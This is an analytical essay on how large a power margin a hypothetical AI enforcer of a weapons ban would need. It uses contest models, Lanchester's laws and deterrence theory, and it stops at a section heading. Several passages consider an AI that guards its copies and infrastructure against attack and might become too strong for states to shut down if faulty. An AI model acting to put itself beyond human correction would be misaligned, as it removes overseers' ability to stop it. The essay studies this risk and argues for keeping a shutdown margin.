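# How Much Stronger Than Everyone Else an Enforcing AI Would Need to Be

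## What an enforcing AI is and what a power margin measures

An enforcing AI, or enforcer, is an AI system or an institution run mainly by AI that has the task and the means to stop states, companies or other AI systems from breaking set rules. Proposals for an enforcer respond to an old problem with agreements between states. Several states may all prefer a world without a certain weapon, yet each may still build it because no higher authority can stop the others from cheating. A strong enough enforcer would remove that reason to build it. But an enforcer that can hold every state to a rule may also be too strong for anyone to correct when it goes wrong.

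Under a ban on one class of weapon, such as engineered pathogens, building or keeping the weapon is defection. The enforcer has to detect defection, which takes sensors or inspectors, access to laboratories and purchase records, and the skill to tell suspicious patterns from innocent activity. It then has to stop or punish the defection by seizing equipment, sabotaging a production line, cutting off trade or, at the extreme, bombing the site. It also has to survive attack, since a state that intends to break the ban has reason to disable the enforcer first. For an AI, survival means guarding data centres, electricity and the files that hold the trained system, and keeping copies in several places. Success at one task does not make up for failure at another, because the enforcer cannot bomb a pathogen site it has not found, and even perfect surveillance is of little use if destroying two buildings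 would end it.

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened the session on strategic advantage in an online reading group about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One participant, Sebastian Hagen, described an enforcing AI that would let human development go on as normal except for blocking existential catastrophes. It would sabotage a secret and dangerous AI project or contain what the project produced, perhaps by interfering only with hardware. Hagen thought it could even wait until the rival system was running if it had a large enough head start in hardware, but did not say how large.

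### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Two of Bostrom's terms are often used to mean an enforcer, but both have broader meanings. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that spread until nobody gained by ignoring it. One of Bostrom's variants does resemble an enforcer. It is a superintelligent machine that acts as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security, and that people hardly notice in daily life.

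An enforcer of the weapon ban can fall short of a singleton on both counts. It doesn't tax anyone or draw borders. It may also lack supremacy, because even if it can catch and stop any one of the states it polices, it may be unable to prevent them from joining together to shut it down. Bostrom allows a set of shared norms to count as an agency, so the states, their treaty and the enforcer might together form a singleton even though the AI alone does not. A single ban would hardly be enough for that, since Bostrom requires a code prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across all of world society.

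Many agents may share the job of enforcement. In a 2007 talk that another member of the reading group transcribed, Stephen Omohundro imagined a large population of AIs and humans living under a common constitution, where everyone has an interest in stopping anyone who starts to break the law.

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the situation. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy. Domination may be much harder because it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones.

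People who expect the first superintelligence to settle who rules now use "decisive strategic advantage" in a military sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls their view the dominance doctrine. It holds that the leader could neutralise all its opponents' defences at little expense or risk, and then forcibly stop every other AI programme by threat or attack. That would certainly be enforcement, but a ban on one class of weapon can hold with much less power. The enforcer has to make attempts to build the weapon fail, or make the builder lose more than the weapon is worth, and it can do either without being able to disarm and govern the builder. Assuming that an enforcer needs a decisive strategic advantage would therefore prejudge how strong it must be.

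### Stronger than whom, in what, and for which task

In 1945 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Joshua Fox, another member of the reading group, suggested that the United States could have dominated the world had it bombed Soviet cities in that first year and quickly built more bombs. A participant writing as Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Both accepted that only the United States had the bomb, but they disagreed about whether that advantage was enough to dominate the world. A phrase like "ten times stronger" leaves the same question open until someone specifies whom the comparison is with, what it measures and which task it is for.

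An enforcer's power margin depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose an enforcer holds 50% of all usable power, meaning power that it can use for the task in the time available, and ten states hold 5% each. The enforcer is ten times as strong as any one state but only as strong as all ten together. Against a coalition of some of the states, the ratio depends on the coalition's size and on what the remaining states do.

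| States that defect together | Ratio if the others stay neutral | Ratio if the others back the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Every row describes the same enforcer with the same resources. With ten equal states, its power ratio over any one state is always ten times its ratio over all ten combined, so requiring it to be stronger than everyone together quickly becomes an extreme demand. To be ten times as strong as the ten states combined, the enforcer would need 91% of all usable power, which would make it a hundred times as strong as each state.

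The example leaves out important complications. Real states are very unequal, ten armies under ten commands seldom fight as well as one army of the same total size, and it isn't obvious beforehand who will end up on which side. Fox's favourite case of a decisive advantage was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others in the group objected that many local rebels had joined the Spanish and that disease had done much of the damage. If they are right, comparing a few hundred with millions misstates the strength of the two sides.

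The size of a power margin also depends on which kind of power is measured. Compute (the processing power that AI runs on), the quality of the AI itself, weapons, information and industrial capacity are all forms of power, and an enforcer could lead in one without leading in the others. It could have twice the compute of all the states together and no soldiers. The reading group debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Diego Caleiro thought this far too demanding, since a project might need to outmatch only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that this smaller target was still large. He said that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that after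 a 1,000-fold rise it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

Christiano also doubted that economic strength turns easily into force. War needs heavy investment in people and equipment, and Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking other people's. Christiano saw one exception as possible but not very likely. If the importance of different resources changed abruptly, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of the resources that now mattered. Such a change could also suddenly shrink an enforcer's margin, even if none of its resources were destroyed.

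The relevant comparison depends on the task. For stopping a defector, the enforcer's strength is compared with that of the defector and any allies it finds. For survival, it is compared with that of everyone who might join an attack, which could be all ten states. A ratio of strength hardly fits detection, which depends on the enforcer's ability to search and a state's ability to hide. A pathogen that a small team can make in one building is much harder to find than a missile that needs factories and test ranges. So the enforcer in the example has no single power margin. It could have a comfortable margin for stopping a lone state, a thin one for surviving a general revolt, and no useful one for finding a hidden laboratory.

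### The smallest margin that works and the largest that is safe

The minimum sufficient margin is the smallest margin at which the enforcer can do its task. The maximum safe margin is the largest at which the others could still stop the enforcer if it went wrong because of a design fault, a takeover by one faction or goals that drifted from the treaty. The need for an upper limit follows from Bostrom's discussion of bad singletons. When one state among many fails, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. These protections don't operate under a bad singleton, which might be stable forever. An enforcer above the maximum safe margin would put the world in much the same position, even if its official remit covered only pathogens.

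The maximum safe margin can be smaller than the minimum margin an enforcer needs. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that an enforcer must be three times as strong as the defectors to stop them, and that three of ten equal states are likely to defect together. The enforcer then needs at least 47% of all usable power. Suppose also that the ten states can shut down a faulty enforcer only if their combined strength is at least one and a half times its own. The enforcer can then safely hold no more than 40%, so no share meets both conditions. An enforcer with 50% could stop the defectors, but the states could not shut it down if it were faulty. If defectors always acted alone, the enforcer would need only 23%, and any share from 23% to 40% would meet both conditions.

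A gap between the two limits can open or close because they use different comparisons. The minimum margin needed for enforcement depends on the defectors who are likely to appear, while the maximum safe margin depends on everyone who could act against the enforcer. Keeping defectors isolated lowers the margin the enforcer needs. Helping states act together against a faulty enforcer, for example by giving them control over its electricity supply, raises the margin they can safely allow.

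### Who holds AI capability now

No enforcing AI of this kind exists, and no single developer holds close to the 50% share of AI resources in the example. Compute is the easiest resource to count. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. OpenAI's lead over its strongest rival was thus about 1.1 to 1, which is within the range of error, and the other four together used two and a half times as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of all working AI compute in the world.

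Much of this power is also rented from cloud companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If an enforcer ran on rented machines, the companies that owned them could switch it off.

AI compute is divided less evenly among countries than among companies. The same group estimates that 72% of it has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. The United States has therefore gained roughly 7 times as much as China, its strongest rival, and 2.6 times as much as all other countries combined, though competing firms own the American share and no one directs it as a whole. Even compute is partly hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents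 into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total compute.

The quality of the models is harder to compare, and the estimates conflict. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Stanford University's AI Index found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). A month later CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. The estimates conflict partly because some measure the gap in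 months and others in score, and a small difference in score can take many months to close.

Tests of particular abilities are more informative for an enforcer than general scores. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out computer attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and a weaker attacker that can keep trying may need only one success.

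The number of capable developers matters too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Nearly anyone can also get some capability from open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. In the first months of 2026, the best of these were on average four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. An enforcer whose margin rested on better AI alone would have to renew it about every four months to stay ahead of everyone with enough chips to run the best open-weight models.

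## How a ratio of strength becomes a chance of winning

An enforcer that holds 50% of all usable power is ten times as strong as any one of ten states that split the rest equally, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often it would win, because weaker sides sometimes beat stronger ones. Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a fight into each side's chance of winning. They apply the same formulas to war, lawsuits, elections and lobbying.

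### The ratio form

In the most common formula, the ratio form, the odds of winning equal the ratio of resources raised to a power m:

p₁ / p₂ = (C₁ / C₂)^m

Here C₁ and C₂ are the resources that the two sides commit, and p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning, which add up to 1. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. At m = 1 the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of resources buys one ticket, so a side with ten times its opponent's resources has a 10 in 11 chance of winning. When m is close to 0, resources hardly matter and the fight is nearly a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches 1, however small its lead.

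Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show in *Contest Functions* how the formula can arise from luck. Each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. A low m means the random factor varies widely, so a weak side often gets lucky enough to beat a strong one.

An enforcer that has to win 99 times in 100 needs odds of 99 to 1, so its ratio of strength must be the mth root of 99.

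| Decisiveness | Ratio for a 90% chance | Ratio for a 99% chance | Ratio for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| m = 2 | 3 to 1 | about 10 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| m = 4 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |

Someone who knew only that m lay between 1 and 4 could misjudge the strength ratio needed for a 99% chance of winning by a factor of about thirty. Reducing the risk of defeat further also takes much more strength when decisiveness is low. Cutting that risk from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times the strength at m = 1, but less than twice the strength at m = 4.

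In the ten-state example, the enforcer's chance of winning depends on how many states unite against it. The figures below assume the remaining states stay neutral.

| States that unite | Ratio | Chance at m = 1 | Chance at m = 2 | Chance at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 5 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

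Greater decisiveness helps the enforcer against every coalition except the one that matches its strength. It also makes unity more valuable to the states. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives a version of the formula for any number of sides, in which a side's chance of winning is its own resources to the power m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the sides. If all ten states fought the enforcer at once, each for itself, the enforcer would win 91% of the time at m = 2, compared with 50% if they fought as one. At m = 1 the states would gain nothing by uniting, because the formula adds up their resources in the same way whether they unite or not.

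All these figures assume that one side wins. Jia and colleagues also describe a formula that allows for a stalemate by adding a constant to the bottom of the fraction. If one state's strength is 1, the enforcer's is 10, m is 2 and the constant is 10, the enforcer wins 90% of the time, loses 1% of the time and reaches a stalemate in the other 9%. A stalemate counts as a failure if the enforcer's task is to close a weapon site.

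### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits any amount at all. The economist Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unrealistic. A country may surrender without a fight and still keep something, since even an unopposed victor finds it costly to locate and carry off all the spoils. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative, the difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on how many more units one side commits than the other:

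p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

The constant k has the same role as m in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, a side needs a lead of about 115 units for a 99% chance, whether the forces are 115 against 0 or 1,115 against 1,000. A ratio of 2 to 1 gives a 98% chance when the forces are 200 and 100, but only 60% when they are 20 and 10.

This makes mid-sized coalitions less dangerous to the enforcer. If k is 0.1 per percentage point of the world's usable power, the enforcer again has about a 99% chance against one state. Against three states acting together its chance is 97%, compared with 92% under the ratio form at m = 2, and against five it is 92%, compared with 80%. Against all ten it is still 50%.

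Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit battles on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He expected the difference form to fit conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. A hunt for hidden pathogen laboratories is more like the second kind, although nobody has estimated k for anything like it.

The choice of formula also affects whether there is a fight at all. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, the first side values the prize at 400 and the second at 100, each unit of effort costs 1, and k is 0.04. The first side commits 65.8 units of effort and the second commits none. The first side then has a 93.3% chance of winning the prize, or gets 93.3% of it if it can be divided, and the second side has the remaining 6.7%. After subtracting the cost of effort, the first side gains 307.4 and the second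 gains 6.7. Neither side could do better by changing only its own effort, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The less interested side gives up because an extra unit of effort never raises its chance of winning by more than k/4, which here is one percentage point. Its prize is worth 100, so that gain is worth at most 1, which is what the unit costs. For the keener side, the same unit can be worth as much as 4. The two sides have equal abilities and costs, so one submits only because it values the prize less. An enforcer might get the same result from a state with a mild interest in a banned weapon, but is unlikely to get it from one that thinks its survival depends on having the weapon.

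Peace is possible under the difference form for the same reason. If both sides value the prize at 100 or less, neither gains by committing a first unit, so both commit nothing and each has half the prize. Under the ratio form, this peace can't last, because when neither side has any forces, whoever buys a single rifle raises its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. One-sided submission can't last either. Once one side gives up, the other can save money by cutting its forces almost to nothing, which gives the first side a reason to arm again.

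*A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) solved the difference form for every pair of valuations and found that each contest has exactly one equilibrium. Peace results when neither side values the prize above 4/k. Submission results when only one side does, or when both do but one values it much more. Otherwise the outcome is what Ewerhart calls insurgency or war. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force, while the weaker side switches unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking with a larger force.

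Ewerhart also found that better weapons often start conflicts and less often end them. Weapons that make each unit count for more raise k, and a higher k lowers the value at which fighting pays. In Hirshleifer's example, doubling k to 0.08 is enough to stop the less keen side from submitting, even though both sides value the prize as before and the keener side still wants it four times as much. The keener side would now commit only 42.5 units against a passive opponent. That opponent could gain 20.8 by attacking with 64.5 units, but only 3.2 by submitting. An enforcer that kept the peace with one generation of weapons could fail to keep it with the next, even if everyone had equal access to the new ones.

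### Lanchester's laws and rivals met one at a time

A contest success function describes one fight. An enforcer that polices ten states may have to fight several times, and each fight uses up some of its strength. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, modelled such losses during the First World War. As Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, explains, one of Lanchester's two models assumes that all the fighters on each side can concentrate their fire on the enemy. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

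dx/dt = −κy and dy/dt = −φx

Here x and y are the sizes of the two forces, κ measures how effective each of y's fighters is, and φ does the same for x's. Dividing one equation by the other gives φx dx = κy dy. Integrating both sides shows that φx² − κy² stays constant throughout the battle. If that quantity is positive at the start, x wins, because y reaches zero while x still has fighters left.

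Under Lanchester's square law, fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in direct proportion to effectiveness, so a force outnumbered two to one needs fighters four times as effective to match its opponent. An enforcer that relied on better AI to make up for having fewer machines would need machines a hundred times as effective if it were outnumbered ten to one.

When the fighters on both sides are equally effective, a side that starts with x units and beats a side of y units finishes with √(x² − y²). Ten units that fight five destroy them all and lose only 1.3. A stronger side therefore does best when it fights its enemies one at a time. If each of ten rivals has a strength of 1, beating one of them takes 1 from the square of the enforcer's strength. Beating all ten in turn takes 10, so the enforcer has to start with slightly more than √10, or about 3.2, times the strength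 of one rival. If the ten fight together, the square of their combined strength is 100, and the enforcer needs more than 10 times the strength of one rival. If they fight as five pairs, one pair after another, it needs about 4.5 times the strength of one rival.

An enforcer exactly ten times as strong as each of ten rivals would have 95% of its force left after fighting them one at a time. If it fought all ten at once, both sides would be wiped out. The advantage of separate battles depends on the enforcer being able to use its whole force against each state while the others wait. Whether states do wait, or unite against the strongest, has to be judged from the historical record.

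Fighting rivals separately gives no advantage when fighters can't see whom they are shooting at. Lanchester's other model, the linear law, covers this case, and Hwang gives guerrilla fighting as an example. Each side's losses then depend on the product of the two forces' sizes, because a larger force is also easier to hit with unaimed fire, so φx − κy stays constant. Under this law the enforcer needs more than ten times one rival's strength to beat ten rivals, whether it fights them in turn or together. States that hid their forces well enough could get much of the benefit of an alliance without forming one.

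Neither law allows for luck. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's model as the ratio form with an infinite m, in which the larger force, adjusted for effectiveness, always wins. Hwang thinks this can mislead. Lanchester's equations approximate a random process, and the approximation is good when the armies are large and unevenly matched. For a close fight between small forces, the figure of 3.2 would be too precise.

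### Why the richer side may not win more

The ratios so far compare what the two sides commit. A rich side rarely commits everything it has, because it has other uses for its money. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work through the ratio form at m = 1 for a rich and a poor country that fight over a prize. Each does best to commit a quarter of the prize's value, however rich it is, as long as both can afford that much. If the prize is worth 100, a country with 1,000 units of resources and a country with 30 both commit 25. Each wins half the time and gains 25 on average after costs. The rich country could commit far more, but the extra chance of winning would not be worth the expense.

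The result changes when the poorer country owns less than a quarter of the prize's value. With only 9 units, it commits all of them. The rich country's best reply is to commit 21, which gives it a 70% chance of winning, even though it is 111 times as rich.

Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Poorer contenders have good reason to put relatively more of their resources into conflict (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008, *The Paradox of Power*). The richer side improves its relative position only when decisiveness is high enough.

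The same three economists had tested the idea in the laboratory. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith's *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people, based on a model in which each side divides its resources between production and conflict. The participants' choices were much closer to the self-interested Nash equilibrium than to the cooperation that would have earned the group the most. They drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially when they kept the same partner from round to round. Later researchers cite the experiments as support for the paradox. The experiments show that people respond to the incentives in the model, but they are weaker evidence about how governments choose between civilian and military spending.

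An enforcer whose only job is to uphold a ban could commit all its resources to that job, so the paradox might apply to it less than to a rich country. The paradox would apply in full to an enforcer that had to borrow soldiers and chips from member states that had other uses for them. A state determined to keep its weapon might then match the force sent against it, even if the member states together were a hundred times as rich.

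### What battles show about decisiveness

Few researchers have tried to measure m in real fighting. Hwang fitted the ratio form to historical battles and estimated m at about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and about 3.42 for 188 engagements in the Second World War. In an otherwise even fight, having 50% more troops would raise the chance of winning to 57% if m is 0.70 and to 80% if m is 3.42. A 99% chance would require a ratio of nearly 700 to 1 at the lower value, which is far beyond anything in the data, and 3.8 to 1 at the higher value.

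The two sets of records measure different things, so they don't show that modern weapons made battles five times as decisive. Hwang had the number of men in each army for the seventeenth century, but only the ratio of the two sides' combat power for the Second World War. Combat power is a broader measure than a head count, so it should predict winners better even if the nature of war had not changed.

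In the seventeenth-century data, the sizes of the armies also did little to predict the winner. Even with the armies' identities and the war they were fighting in added, Hwang's ratio form picked the right winner in 67.6% of battles, where a coin toss would get half. The difference form got 65.4%. Hwang tentatively preferred the ratio form after fitting a more general formula that includes both. For the Second World War, the ratio form was right 84% of the time, but Hwang couldn't test the difference form because the records give no absolute numbers.

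Soldiers have a much older rule of thumb, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The rule doesn't specify how likely the attack is to succeed. If the two sides are otherwise equal, 3 to 1 gives a 75% chance at m = 1, 90% at m = 2 and 99% at m = 4. But the rule exists because defenders usually have an advantage, which Jia and Skaperdas account for by giving each side a weight in the formula. If the weights are set so that 3 to 1 gives the attacker only an even chance, then at m = 2 the attacker would need about 30 to 1 for a 99% chance. With the same weights and m, the enforcer with ten times the strength of each state would have a 92% chance against one state defending its own laboratory, and only 55% against three defending it together.

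Battle records don't suggest that anything special happens at 3 to 1. Jia and Skaperdas report that Rotte and Schmidt used records of many battles since 1600 to estimate what helps an attacker win. On average, the attackers had about 2.2 times the defenders' strength. Raising that ratio by one, roughly from double to triple the defenders' strength, went with a rise of 5 percentage points in the chance of victory. An advantage in leadership went with a rise of 45 points, morale 27, intelligence 26, logistics 20 and surprise 14. Better technology had no clear effect.

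Those figures probably understate the importance of superior numbers. A commander can keep adding units of force, while the estimate for leadership already covers the whole step from no advantage to having one. The military historians who judged leadership and morale also knew who had won, so they may have credited the winners with both. Jia and Skaperdas think this bias is limited, because other researchers who used the same records found fewer strong links than hindsight would have produced. Rotte and Schmidt themselves concluded that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period.

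Armies also don't meet at random. A commander who expects to lose will avoid battle if possible, and one who faces a strong position will bring more troops. Both habits make larger numbers look less useful than they would be in a fight that neither side could avoid. Most of the recorded engagements also lasted a day or less, while an enforcer's campaign against a weapons programme could last for months, giving a larger side time to recover from bad luck and a smaller side time to find help.

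Evidence from whole conflicts suggests that resources matter even less. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) combined 75 years of data on 161 countries and found that, in the roughly 30% of conflicts with a clear victor, 12% more military spending went with only a 0.52% higher probability of winning. If that means about half a percentage point in an even contest, it corresponds to an m of roughly 0.2. However, spending is a poor measure of what a country commits to a particular war, as the paradox of power implies, and the country's opponents may also be spending more. The finding is therefore better evidence that a large budget doesn't buy victory than that m is really so low.

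A technology with a high m would help an enforcer win with a small lead, which its designers might want, but it would equally help a state that wanted to rule the others. Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that rivals with no authority above them can go on balancing production against fighting only if decisiveness (m) is low enough. Otherwise, their anarchy may give way to a hierarchy.

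High decisiveness would also make it easier to find a margin that is both sufficient and safe. Suppose the enforcer needs a 99% chance of beating any lone defector, and the ten states together need a 90% chance of shutting down the enforcer if it is faulty. At m = 2, the enforcer needs at least 50% of all usable power, but the states can safely allow it no more than 25%. At m = 4, it needs 24% and they can allow 37%, so any share in between meets both requirements. The two limits cross at an m of about 3, which is below Hwang's estimate for the Second World War and far above the one for the seventeenth century. If three states defect together, the enforcer needs 49% even at m = 4, which is more than the 37% the states can safely allow.

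## How much power it takes to deter defection by threat of punishment

An enforcer never has to fight a state that decides not to defect. If every state expects to lose more from building a banned weapon than it would gain, the enforcer can uphold the ban without firing a shot. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as a choice like any other, in which people commit an offence if it promises them more than they could get by spending their time and resources elsewhere. An actor that cares only about its average result therefore complies when

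p × f > g

The threat of punishment deters defection when pf > g, where p is the chance of punishment, f is the size of the penalty and g is the gain from defecting. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 3, the chance of punishment has to exceed one in three. The enforcer's power margin matters only through p, because the enforcer has to find and reach the defector, and through f, because it has to be able to inflict the loss it threatens.

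Becker's condition describes deterrence by punishment, in which the defector is penalized but keeps its gain. Deterrence by denial takes away the gain. If the enforcer both destroys the weapon and imposes the penalty, the defector gains only when it escapes, and the required chance of punishment falls from 33% to 25%. Denial without a penalty requires the enforcer to succeed far more often. If a state loses only 0.1 from a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile unless the enforcer stops more than 90% of attempts.

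A weak enforcer may still be able to punish. In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) found that a defender much weaker than its opponent does best to rely on punishment alone, and gave North Korea since the Cold War as an example. Similarly, an enforcer that couldn't defeat a state's army might still keep the state from breaking a ban by threatening its ports and trade.

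### Certainty and severity

In Becker's condition, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Catching offenders is expensive, so Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average penalty they can expect, society does best with a tiny chance of punishment and an enormous penalty. An enforcer that followed this policy would do little surveillance and punish very severely.

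Evidence from criminal justice points the other way. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin found especially convincing, three found no clear effect from harsher punishment. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicides. Young people in Florida didn't offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men thought jail for car theft became about 5 percentage points more likely when they reached adulthood, but reported no clear change in their behaviour.

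The other two studies did find an effect. In California, people who faced at least 25 years in prison for their next serious conviction were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who didn't. The cost of those sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In an experiment on unpaid fines, the threat of a short but nearly certain jail stay led many people to pay.

Most of these studies measured the effect of making long sentences longer, so they don't show that severity is useless. As Nagin notes, the people with unpaid fines responded to a penalty that was both certain and unpleasant. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain punishment fails Becker's test. The evidence on speed of punishment is less settled. NSI (2024), a research company, ranks it second to certainty and ahead of severity, while Nagin points out that a person may rationally prefer to get a jail term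 over with.

Becker showed that offenders who respond more to certainty than to severity must like risk. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* offers a reason they might. In its model, people close to a disastrous threshold can do best by offending even if they lose on average, because success lifts them clear of the threshold and failure leaves them hardly worse off. Harsher penalties then add little deterrence. A government that expects to fall unless it gets a banned weapon may be in the same position.

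Nagin also thinks that police deter crime mainly by being present, and much less by making arrests. If the same is true of weapon bans, inspectors working inside laboratories may deter violations more than a bomber force that costs the same.

### Making the threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling stressed that a threat must come with a promise not to punish those who comply. When a guard threatens to shoot an intruder who takes another step, the intruder has a reason to stop only if he believes that the guard will shoot if he keeps going and won't shoot if he stops.

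To account for the enforcer's promise not to punish innocent states, Becker's condition has to use the difference between a state's chance of punishment if it defects and its chance if it complies. Suppose the gain from defecting is 1, the penalty is 3, and the enforcer punishes 10% of innocent states, through error or malice. It then has to punish more than 43% of defectors to deter defection, compared with 33% if it never punished innocent states. A more powerful enforcer may find it harder to make this promise credibly, because the states have less protection if it breaks its word.

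It is also hard to make states believe the threat. Punishing a state that has already defected hurts the enforcer too, and can't undo the defection. The harm to the enforcer is far greater if the state can retaliate with nuclear weapons. An enforcer that expects to deal with the same states for years has a reason to punish anyway, to protect its reputation. But Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, point out that potential attackers have to spend effort learning a defender's reputation, and that in standard models, even a small amount of such effort makes successful deterrence unstable.

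A very large penalty can be less believable than a moderate one. *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2025) gives the example of a country that threatens to answer a small offence with a nuclear weapon. If the country has few such weapons, it may prefer to save them for deterring later and worse offences, and a rival that expects this will commit the small offence. An enforcer therefore needs penalties of several sizes, including one it would really use against a minor breach.

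### Why capacity matters as well as strength

An enforcer may be far stronger than any single state and still be unable to punish many at once. It may have only one strike force, or enough inspectors to prove only two cases at a time. Suppose ten states each gain 1 by defecting, the penalty is 3, and the enforcer can punish two states at once. If more than two defect, it punishes two of them at random. The table compares this enforcer with one that can punish four.

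| States that defect | Chance of punishment with capacity for 2 | Average result of defecting | Chance of punishment with capacity for 4 | Average result of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −2.0 | 100% | −2.0 |
| 3 | 67% | −1.0 | 100% | −2.0 |
| 5 | 40% | −0.2 | 80% | −1.4 |
| 7 | 29% | +0.1 | 57% | −0.7 |
| 10 | 20% | +0.4 | 40% | −0.2 |

If the enforcer can punish two states, universal compliance is stable, because any state that defected alone would certainly be punished. Universal defection is also stable, because each defector then has only a 20% chance of being punished, and it would take 33% to make it comply. The same enforcer could therefore end up with every state complying or every state defecting, depending on what the states expect of one another. If it can punish four, a defector's risk is always at least 40%, so only universal compliance is stable.

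Jehiel and Leduc prove the general rule for actors that move at the same time. To rule out mass defection, the enforcer's capacity divided by the number of actors has to exceed the gain divided by the penalty. Capacity must therefore grow with the number of actors. In this example, ten states require capacity for four punishments, and a hundred laboratories would require capacity for 34. A larger penalty can make up for some missing capacity. With capacity for two punishments, any penalty above 5 would also rule out mass defection among the ten states, if they believed in the penalty and responded to its severity as the formula assumes.

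More capacity can also mean less punishment. An enforcer that can punish only two of ten defecting states punishes two in every round and deters none of them. If it could punish four, all ten would comply and it would not have to punish any. The extra capacity may be needed only temporarily. If allies supplied it and later left, the states could keep complying as long as each expected the others to.

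### Announcing who comes first

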